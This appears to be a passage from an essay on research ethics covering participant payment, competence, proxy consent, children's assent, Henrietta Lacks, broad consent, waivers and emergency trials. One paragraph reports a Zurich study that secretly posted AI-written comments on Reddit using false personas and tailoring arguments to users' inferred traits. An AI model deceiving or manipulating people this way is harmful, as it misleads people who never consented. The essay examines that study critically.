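Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested the first two premises on people deciding whether to join real trials. One trial compared ways to stop smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned 654 people eligible for the smoking trial and 642 eligible for the walking trial to different offers of payment, and recorded how many consented.

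| Trial | No payment | Lower payment | Higher payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 21.8% consented | 35.9% ($200) | 47.1% ($500) |
| Walking in hospital | 45.4% consented | 48.1% ($100) | 43.0% ($300) |

Payment clearly increased enrolment in the smoking trial but made no significant difference in the walking trial. To test whether money made people discount risks, Halpern and colleagues asked participants to rate the trial's risk on a ten-point scale. If money did this, higher payments should have increased enrolment more among people who thought the trial risky. The researchers found no evidence of this in either trial, and the results were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. People offered more money spent as long on the risk sections of the consent form as those offered less, understood the trial as well and felt no more coerced.

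This is good evidence against the second premise for moderate payments in fairly safe studies. It is weaker evidence about Phase 1 trials, where the typical payment is about six times the largest in the experiment. *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials* cites earlier findings that healthy volunteers generally consider the risks low but still base decisions on the risks of particular trials. They may be right that the risks are low, since serious harm in these trials is rare.

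The third premise is plausible if "discounting" a risk means misjudging it, but someone who accepts a known risk for money has not misjudged it. People make the same trade when they take dangerous jobs, and few people think that makes their contracts invalid.

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, also reject the argument from risk, but they think high pay can undermine voluntariness in another way. A woman who distrusts the researchers might judge the risks accurately and strongly prefer not to take part, but still find the money impossible to refuse. They suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros until there is better evidence, and checking whether larger payments lead to more regret or dropouts.

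Such cases are possible, but there is little evidence for a limit that low. People offered $500 in the smoking trial did not, on average, report feeling more coerced, although a few may have. The proposal also exempts compensation for participants' time and inconvenience, though Al and colleagues conceded that the kinds of payment can be hard to tell apart. If the worry is that money is irresistible, the reason for paying it should not matter, because a poor volunteer who can't refuse $3,000 will find it no easier to refuse when it is called compensation.

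Payment seems to encourage people to lie about their eligibility for a study. *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, a randomised survey experiment with American adults, found that even the smallest payment prompted substantial deception, and larger payments did not appear to prompt more. Someone who hides a heart condition to get into a drug trial could be badly hurt, so researchers should verify eligibility where they can, however much they pay.

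Low pay raises the opposite worry, that researchers exploit participants. In *Death and Taxes*, a Phase 1 volunteer estimated that she earned about three dollars an hour after tax. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes the danger that sponsors will move studies to poor areas, where people with few other sources of cash will accept very low pay. The bioethicists Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch have argued that review boards should start asking whether payments are high enough.

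Al and colleagues replied that nobody has a claim to an incentive, so withholding one exploits nobody. This is a fair point about incentives alone, but boards usually see a single sum that doesn't separate the incentive from other payment. If they cut that sum because the volunteer is poor, he faces the same risks for less money. A board that is uneasy about a large fee should first ask whether the study is too dangerous.

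High pay might also shift the burdens of research onto the poor. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence that payment disproportionately drew in people on lower incomes. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients.

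In June 2026, the HHS inspector general asked the public whether some payments to participants should be explicitly protected under federal anti-kickback law, which bans payments made to win business that federal health programmes cover. According to Ropes & Gray, the questions included whether to cap payments, restrict them to people in financial need, or rely on IRBs to review the amounts and how they are advertised. The inspector general was mainly concerned with fraud, such as companies using trial payments to steer patients towards their other products. HHS's separate plan to clarify terms in the Common Rule, reportedly including "undue influence", bears more directly on consent.

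### Competence

Some people cannot decide for themselves whether to take part in research, even when nobody pressures them. Assessors usually look for four abilities, which the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso did much to define. In a trial where a computer randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo, a patient shows understanding if she can explain the random assignment in her own words. She shows appreciation if she recognises that it applies to her. A patient who can explain random assignment but insists that the computer knows she needs the real drug has understanding without appreciation. She shows reasoning if she can compare the trial with the alternatives and work out how each would affect her life. She must also be able to express a choice and keep to it long enough for others to act on it.

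Research on therapeutic misconception suggests that a competent person may make the same mistake about the computer. But she can usually correct it once someone explains, so an assessor should explain again before deciding that a wrong answer shows incompetence.

Assessors judge whether a person is competent to make a particular decision, because some decisions are harder than others. Someone may be able to decide about giving a blood sample but not about an operation with several unfamiliar risks. Competence can also change over time, and the Belmont Report recommends reassessing people periodically.

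The best-known instrument for research is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), which Appelbaum and Grisso published in 2001. An interviewer describes the actual study in short pieces, asks the person to explain each piece, and then asks how the study applies to them and why they would or wouldn't join. The interview takes about 15 to 20 minutes and produces separate scores for understanding (0 to 26), appreciation (0 to 6), reasoning (0 to 8) and expressing a choice (0 to 2). There is no overall pass mark, so the assessor still has to decide whether the person's abilities are good enough for the study in question.

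In *Preservation of the Capacity to Appoint a Proxy Decision Maker* (2011), Scott Kim and colleagues interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's disease. Psychiatrists judged 106 of them unable to consent to a drug trial and 157 unable to consent to a trial of brain surgery, but 40 of the 106 and 86 of the 157 could competently choose someone to decide for them. A researcher who tests only whether patients can consent to the trial will therefore miss many who could appoint a proxy.

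### Consent by proxy

The Nuremberg Code did not allow consent by proxy, but all three later documents do. The current text of the Common Rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*, allows consent from a "legally authorized representative". State law usually determines who qualifies. AAHRPP, which accredits research oversight programmes, notes that guardians or other surrogate decision makers qualify in some states but not in others. Where no law addresses who qualifies, the Common Rule allows consent from anyone who may consent to the person's ordinary care under the institution's policy.

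A proxy can decide by substituted judgment, choosing what the person would have chosen, or by best interests, choosing what is best for that person. The Belmont Report favours best interests. It recommends choosing proxies who understand the person's situation, and letting them observe the research and withdraw the person if necessary. The World Medical Association requires proxies to consider the person's preferences and values, which is closer to substituted judgment.

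The choice of standard matters most when a study offers the participant no benefit. Giving blood solely to help others is never in a patient's best medical interests, even if it does him almost no harm, so a strict best-interests standard would forbid it. Substituted judgment permits it if he would have wanted to help, but that standard can't guide a decision for an infant, who has never had a view about research.

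Consent by proxy depends partly on proxies knowing what the person would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which proxies predicted patients' choices about hypothetical treatments. The proxies were right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

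Coppolino and Ackerson (2001), in *Do Surrogate Decision Makers Provide Accurate Consent for Intensive Care Research?*, asked 100 patients awaiting heart surgery, and their proxies, about two hypothetical studies. Among patients whose proxies consented, 16% would have refused the safer study and 20% the riskier one. With error rates like these, a proxy's consent should not be enough to expose someone to serious risk for other people's benefit.

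Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, researchers may include people who cannot consent only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or involves no more than minimal risk and burden. Reiter's (2024) comparison of versions shows that the rules have loosened in one way since 2013. In 2013, research that would not benefit these people was acceptable only if people able to consent could not take their place. Researchers may now also include them when leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen disparities.

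### Children and the weight of a refusal

In American law, parents give "permission" for a child's participation and the child gives "assent", meaning affirmative agreement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), a child who merely fails to object has not assented. The number of parents who must agree depends on the risk and the possible benefit:

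| Type of study | Permission normally required |
|---|---|
| Minimal risk | One parent may be enough |
| Higher risk, with possible direct benefit to the child | One parent may be enough |
| Slightly above minimal risk, with no direct benefit but likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Both parents |
| Other research on a serious problem affecting children | Both parents, and the HHS secretary must approve after consulting experts and the public |

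The IRB decides whether children are capable of assenting, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. It may replace parental permission with another safeguard when permission would not protect the child, as in some research on abused children.

A child's refusal normally keeps her out of a study, but her assent is not necessary if the study offers an important health benefit available only through the research. A six-year-old with leukaemia may therefore have to accept an injection she doesn't want. The Belmont Report makes the same exception for anyone who cannot consent, allowing researchers to override an objection only to provide a therapy unavailable elsewhere. The World Medical Association holds that dissent "should be respected" and states no exception.

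### A case of moderate dementia

Suppose researchers invite a retired bus driver with moderate dementia to join a study of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Taking part will not help him, and it involves a brain scan, a blood sample and a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from the spine with a needle.

The researchers should begin by assessing whether the prospective participant can decide for himself whether to join the study. He tells the interviewer that he would like to help, but after two explanations he still believes that the needle will restore his memory, so he can't consent to the study. He does say consistently that he wants his daughter to make such decisions for him, and he may well be competent to choose her, but she still needs legal authority under state law.

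Next, the review board should ask whether the study needs him. If people with milder dementia who can still consent would do just as well, the researchers should recruit them instead. If the study concerns the moderate stage, they have a good reason to include him, and the risks become the main issue. The scan and blood sample probably count as minimal risk. A lumbar puncture can cause a severe headache lasting several days, so a board could reasonably put it above that level, and the Declaration of Helsinki would then exclude it. The Common Rule sets no fixed limit for adults like him and requires only that the risks be reasonable and that the study include additional safeguards. Since his daughter may be wrong about his wishes, the board should leave the lumbar puncture out.

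His daughter must then decide about the scan and blood sample. His medical interests don't favour taking part, so she needs some evidence of what he would have wanted. She has good grounds to agree if he gave blood for thirty years and talked about leaving his brain to science, but much weaker grounds if she knows only that he was generous.

Suppose the daughter and her father both agree, but at the scanner he becomes frightened and asks to go home. The scan is not a therapy, so the Belmont Report's exception does not apply. The researchers must stop, even though his daughter has consented and his fear may come from confusion. They could ask him again on another day, but if he still objects, they have to leave him out of the study.

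## Henrietta Lacks, broad consent and research without consent

Much research now uses tissue and medical records that hospitals collected for other reasons, and people cannot object to this research if nobody tells them about it. Debates about whether researchers should ask for consent first often start with the case of Henrietta Lacks.

### What happened to Henrietta Lacks

In January 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore found that Lacks, a 30-year-old Black mother of five, had cervical cancer. She agreed to radium treatment, which required surgery under general anaesthetic. While she was unconscious, a surgeon cut two small samples from her cervix and gave them to George Gey, the hospital's head of tissue research. Nobody had asked her for permission to use her tissue for research.

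Gey wanted human cells that would go on dividing in the laboratory. His earlier samples had died, but Lacks's cancer cells survived. He called the cell line HeLa, after the first letters of her names, and gave it free to scientists around the world, who used it in work on the polio vaccine, in vitro fertilisation and many diseases. Lacks died of the cancer on 4 October 1951.

Accounts differ on why the surgeon took the tissue. Beskow (2016) wrote in *Lessons from HeLa Cells* that doctors took samples during her diagnosis and treatment and passed portions to a researcher, as was common at the time. In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc* (2024), a case in the US District Court for the District of Maryland, her estate alleges that the samples had nothing to do with her care. The difference would matter today because researchers need consent to take extra tissue but often don't need it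 to use tissue left over from care.

Lacks's relatives did not learn what had become of her cells until 1973, when a scientist asked them for blood samples. Rebecca Skloot, whose book *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* (2010) made the case famous, reported that some relatives thought the scientists were testing them for cancer.

In March 2013, a team in Germany published the genome of a HeLa line online. *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments* reports that a press release denied that the data revealed anything about Lacks's descendants. This was wrong because, as Hudson and Collins (2013) explained in *Biospecimen policy*, the sequence could support inferences about her family, although their significance was uncertain. The team withdrew the data after the family objected.

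Officials from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then met the family three times. They discussed making the data freely available, withholding it, or releasing it only to researchers who applied for access, and the family unanimously chose the last. Two family members joined the group that reviews applications. The agreement gave the family no money, and laboratories without NIH funding could still sequence the cells and publish the results.

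### Consent, privacy and profit

The family has complaints about consent, privacy and profit, and resolving one does not resolve the others. If Gey had asked Lacks and she had agreed, there would be no complaint about consent, but she could not have consented for her grandchildren to the publication of DNA they share with her. The 2013 agreement gave the family some control over that DNA but no share of the profits. Paying her estate would not resolve the complaint about consent, because nobody asked her.

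The lawsuits are about profit. Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cell line (Insurance Journal, 2026), but many companies have patented ways of using it. Lacks's estate settled with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific in 2023. It settled with the drug companies Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March (Insurance Journal, 2026). The terms are confidential.

The estate is also suing Ultragenyx, which uses HeLa cells to manufacture gene therapies, for unjust enrichment. The estate must show that Lacks conferred a benefit on the company, that the company knew of the benefit, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair. Ultragenyx argued that the claim came too late and that its business was too remote from the original wrong. In May 2024 the judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. Boardman (2025), in *Lacks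 v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*, then denied the company's request for judgment on the written claims alone. *Henrietta Lacks*, by the estate's lawyers at Seeger Weiss, describes the case as still active.

Because the other companies settled, no court has decided whether they owed the family anything. The best-known American precedent, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), supports patients' claims about consent more than their claims to profits. A doctor had developed a patented cell line from a leukaemia patient's spleen. The California Supreme Court held that the patient did not own the cells once they had left his body, but that the doctor should have disclosed his research and financial interests before operating.

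Today's Common Rule would address only part of the complaint about consent. If the surgeon cut extra tissue for research, Gey would need Lacks's consent and an IRB's approval. Where appropriate, he would also have to tell her that her tissue might be used for profit and whether she would receive a share. If he received only tissue left over from her diagnosis, he could probably use it without asking, provided he could not tell whose it was. The rule protects only living people, so it would not cover research on her cells after she died in October 1951. Researchers would need her relatives' consent to take their blood, but the team that published the HeLa genome broke no law or rule.

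### Samples without names

The Common Rule does not cover research on stored samples if the researcher cannot readily identify the donors. Suppose a hospital removes a woman's tumour and keeps the tissue its pathologists do not need. It replaces her name with a random code and agrees never to give researchers the key. Under the rule, a study of that tissue involves no human subject, so a researcher does not need consent even to sequence the tumour's whole genome.

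This made sense when the main danger of research was physical, since nobody can injure a patient by studying tissue she no longer has. The remaining risk is that someone will work out whose tissue it is, and removing a name does less to prevent this than it once did. Researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous genetic data. Meeder and Doerr (2025) argue in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that review boards now judge privacy by a standard that means less and less, because almost all health data can be traced back to someone.

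A researcher who could identify a donor will not necessarily do so, because, as Beskow pointed out, identifying someone usually takes intent, technical skill and a motive. A federally funded researcher who identified a donor would also be conducting research on a human subject without approval, which breaks the Common Rule. Since the 2017 revision, federal agencies have had to reconsider what counts as "identifiable" at least every four years.

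In September 2015, HHS and 15 other departments and agencies proposed treating research on any living person's sample as research on a human subject, whether or not the researcher could identify the donor. Researchers would have needed consent to use nearly all samples, including those left over from surgery, but people could have given it once for many future studies.

Supporters argued that people should control what happens to material from their bodies, and that genetics had made anonymity unreliable. *Beyond regulatory compression* welcomed the proposal because it recognised a continuing connection between people and their samples. The agencies also claimed that most of the public wanted researchers to ask permission.

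Most commenters opposed the proposed change. Critics feared that patients would get one more form to sign on admission, at great expense to hospitals, and that delays would lead to deaths. The proposal was also inconsistent, because it would have required consent for research on an anonymous blood sample but not on an anonymous medical record, which might reveal more.

The Federal Register reported figures from a California health department employee on the department's attempt to get parents' consent for research on blood spots left over from newborn screening. Staff asked only 52% of new parents, and 90% of those agreed, so the department had consent for about 47% of babies. Only about 5% of parents refused. Staff never asked the other 48%, so the critics were right that asking is hard to organise.

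The agencies dropped the proposal in January 2017, saying the comments had raised doubts about what the public wanted. Many commenters preferred penalties for anyone who re-identifies a sample. Penalties might protect privacy well, but they would not help a donor who objects to the research itself.

### Broad consent

The agencies did keep broad consent, as an option for identifiable material. It differs from other kinds of consent in how much the donor agrees to at the start:

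| Type of consent | What the donor agrees to | What happens when a new study comes along |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific | One study that the researcher has described | The researcher asks again |
| Broad | Future research within stated limits | Someone checks that the study is within those limits |
| Blanket | Any future research | The study can go ahead |
| Dynamic | Whatever the donor chooses, usually through a website or app | The donor can receive news of the study and change her choices |

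The terms overlap in practice, and some surveys use "blanket" and "broad" for the same thing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, someone asking for broad consent must disclose:

- the foreseeable risks and possible benefits, how far records will stay confidential, and that participation is voluntary
- the types of research that may follow, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them
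- which information or samples researchers might use, whether they might share them, and what kinds of institutions might receive them
- how long storage and use may last, which can be indefinitely
- that donors will not hear about specific studies, and might have refused some of them, unless the researchers plan to provide details
- that donors may not receive results that matter for their health, unless they certainly will
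- whom to contact with questions or after a research-related harm
- where appropriate, possible commercial profit and whole-genome sequencing

An IRB cannot leave any of these elements out. If someone refuses broad consent, no IRB can later waive consent for storing that person's identifiable material or using it in research. A hospital that offers broad consent therefore has to record whom it asked and what they answered, and check those answers before each study. Some institutions have decided that it is easier not to ask for broad consent, because they then have no refusals to track and can still apply for waivers, get consent for each study or remove the identifiers.

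A refusal also achieves less than a patient might expect. The hospital can still remove her name from the sample and give the sample to researchers, because the Common Rule does not require consent once her name is removed. This may be acceptable to a patient who refused because she feared for her privacy, but refusing does not help a patient who objects to the research itself.

### Can anyone consent to an undesigned study?

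One objection to broad consent is that donors cannot give informed consent to studies that have not yet been designed. A woman who gives blood in 2026 cannot know whether a researcher in 2040 will use it to study cancer or something she considers immoral, so she cannot weigh that study's purpose and risks. The Common Rule requires a warning that donors might have refused some of the studies, which is a partial concession to this objection.

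The usual reply is that she consents to a system of governance. She can understand now what kinds of research it allows, who will choose the studies and whether she can withdraw. Similarly, someone can knowingly appoint a trustee to manage her savings without knowing what the trustee will buy.

The reply is convincing only if there is a system to agree to. Beskow criticised the 2015 proposal because it would have removed IRB review of later studies without replacing it with other independent oversight. The final rule is better because researchers who rely on broad consent to exempt a study from full review still need a limited review, in which the IRB checks that the study falls within what donors agreed to.

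The case of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, tests both arguments. In the early 1990s, members who were worried about the tribe's high rate of diabetes gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University. The consent form described the purpose as studying the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Members found out in 2003 and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 of them and return the samples.

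If the objection is right, the donors did not consent to any of the later studies, because they knew nothing about them. The governance reply leads to almost the same conclusion. Schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder, so that study arguably fits the wording of the form, but people who had talked with the researchers about diabetes would not have expected it. The migration study does not fit the wording, because migration is not a disorder. The form also did not describe any body that would choose later studies on the donors' behalf.

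The two arguments lead to different conclusions about a better arrangement. Suppose the researchers had explained that they might study any aspect of the tribe's health or history, but only with the approval of a committee that included tribal members. The objection implies that consent to the migration study would still have been invalid. That seems too strict, because the donors would have known that such a study was possible and who could stop it.

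Individual consent also leaves out people who are affected by a study but do not take part in it. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon, which also affected members who never gave blood. Removing names would not have prevented this, since the samples would still have come from the Havasupai. The Common Rule weighs a study's risks to individuals but not to groups, so Meeder and Doerr recommend that researchers consult the communities their work affects.

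### What donors accept

Surveys give some support to both sides. In a 2007–2008 survey of 4,659 American adults that Beskow reviewed, 48% preferred to consent once to all approved research, 42% preferred to decide on each study, and 10% wanted to choose categories of research. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations* reports another national survey, in which nearly 44% found a single open-ended consent unacceptable. In that survey, 38% called it the worst option, but 45% said the same of being asked in real time about each study.

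People often accept arrangements they would not choose. In a telephone survey in Iowa, 78% supported a system in which the hospital would use leftover samples unless the patient objected, but only 18% preferred that system. Beskow also described an experiment that randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read about a research collection with either broad or study-specific consent. The type of consent made little difference to their willingness to join, which was 76% with broad consent and 74% with study-specific.

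However, the experiment was hypothetical, and people who accept broad consent with oversight may not accept research without consent. In *A survey of patient perspectives on the research use of health information*, most patients were comfortable with researchers using de-identified samples without asking, but more than a third were unsure or uncomfortable. A reasonable policy would be to tell patients clearly about research on leftover tissue and make it easy for them to object. Beskow thought this approach deserved more consideration, and it would cost much less than getting everyone's signature.

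### When a board can waive consent

Suppose researchers want to know whether a common heartburn medicine weakens bones. They plan to study the records of 60,000 patients over fifteen years and match them by name and date of birth with fracture records from other hospitals. The IRB can waive consent only if it finds that the study meets all five of the Common Rule's conditions.

The study must involve no more than minimal risk. Nobody will touch the patients or change their treatment, so the main danger is a leak of their data. The researchers can meet this condition with good security. It must also be impracticable to carry out the study without the waiver. Many of these patients will have moved, and those who reply may be healthier than those who don't, which would distort the results. Saving postage is not a good enough reason.

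The 2017 revision added the condition that the study could not practicably use the records without identifiers. The researchers need names to match the two sets of records. But if a hospital office could match them and hand over coded data, the researchers would not need identifiers. The board should then refuse the waiver, though the researchers might not need one to use coded data.

The waiver must not adversely affect patients' rights or welfare, as it would if the hospital had promised never to use the records for research. Finally, the researchers must give patients further information afterwards whenever appropriate. Writing to all 60,000 would probably achieve little if the medicine turned out to be safe, but if it caused fractures, patients still taking it should hear about that.

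Many hospital studies now avoid this test. Meeder and Doerr report that boards increasingly treat reviews of medical records as exempt, and exempt research does not require consent. A separate waiver covers studies of public benefit programmes that state or local officials run or approve. Strangely, this waiver does not require minimal risk, although losing a benefit could hurt someone far more than a study of old records would.

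A recent experiment on Reddit is a harder case. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as, for example, a rape survivor or a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter, and for some comments an AI model first guessed the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. A university ethics committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and obey the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI comments. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did neither. The Common Rule did not govern this Swiss study, but its waiver conditions can be used to assess it. The researchers considered the risk low because they had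 checked each comment for harmful content, while the forum's moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation. The researchers also argued that asking for consent would have made the study unfeasible, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate without knowing which opponents were human. The case for a waiver is weakest on participants' rights, because users had joined a forum that prohibited such comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, and most users learned of it from the moderators' announcement in April 2025.

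### Emergency research

The ordinary waiver doesn't cover risky trials of emergency treatment. But a patient with a severe head injury can't consent, and doctors may have to treat her before they can find a relative. In 1996 the FDA and HHS created a narrow exception for such research.

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Their condition must prevent them from consenting, treatment must need to begin before a representative could feasibly consent, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. Taking part must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit, with risks that are reasonable given their condition. The study must also be impracticable without the exception.

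Researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will take place, announce it publicly before it starts and publish the results. They must try to reach a representative within the time available for treatment, or else give a family member the chance to object. An independent committee monitors the data. Patients or their families must hear about the trial as soon as feasible, and may then withdraw.

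A trial of treatments for prolonged seizures, which Silbergleit and colleagues published in 2012, fits these conditions well. Paramedics gave 893 patients either one drug injected into the thigh muscle or another injected into a vein. Patients could not consent during a seizure, and finding a vein delays urgent treatment. On arrival at hospital, seizures had stopped without further medicine in 73% of patients given the muscle injection and 63% of those given the drug into a vein.

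The trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, was more doubtful. From 2003 to 2006, ambulance crews gave badly bleeding patients either PolyHeme or saline, since ambulances rarely carried blood. But patients in the PolyHeme group could keep receiving it in hospital for up to twelve hours instead of donated blood. Within thirty days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group had died, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The exception was hard to justify once patients had reached the hospital, because donated blood was a proven treatment and available there.
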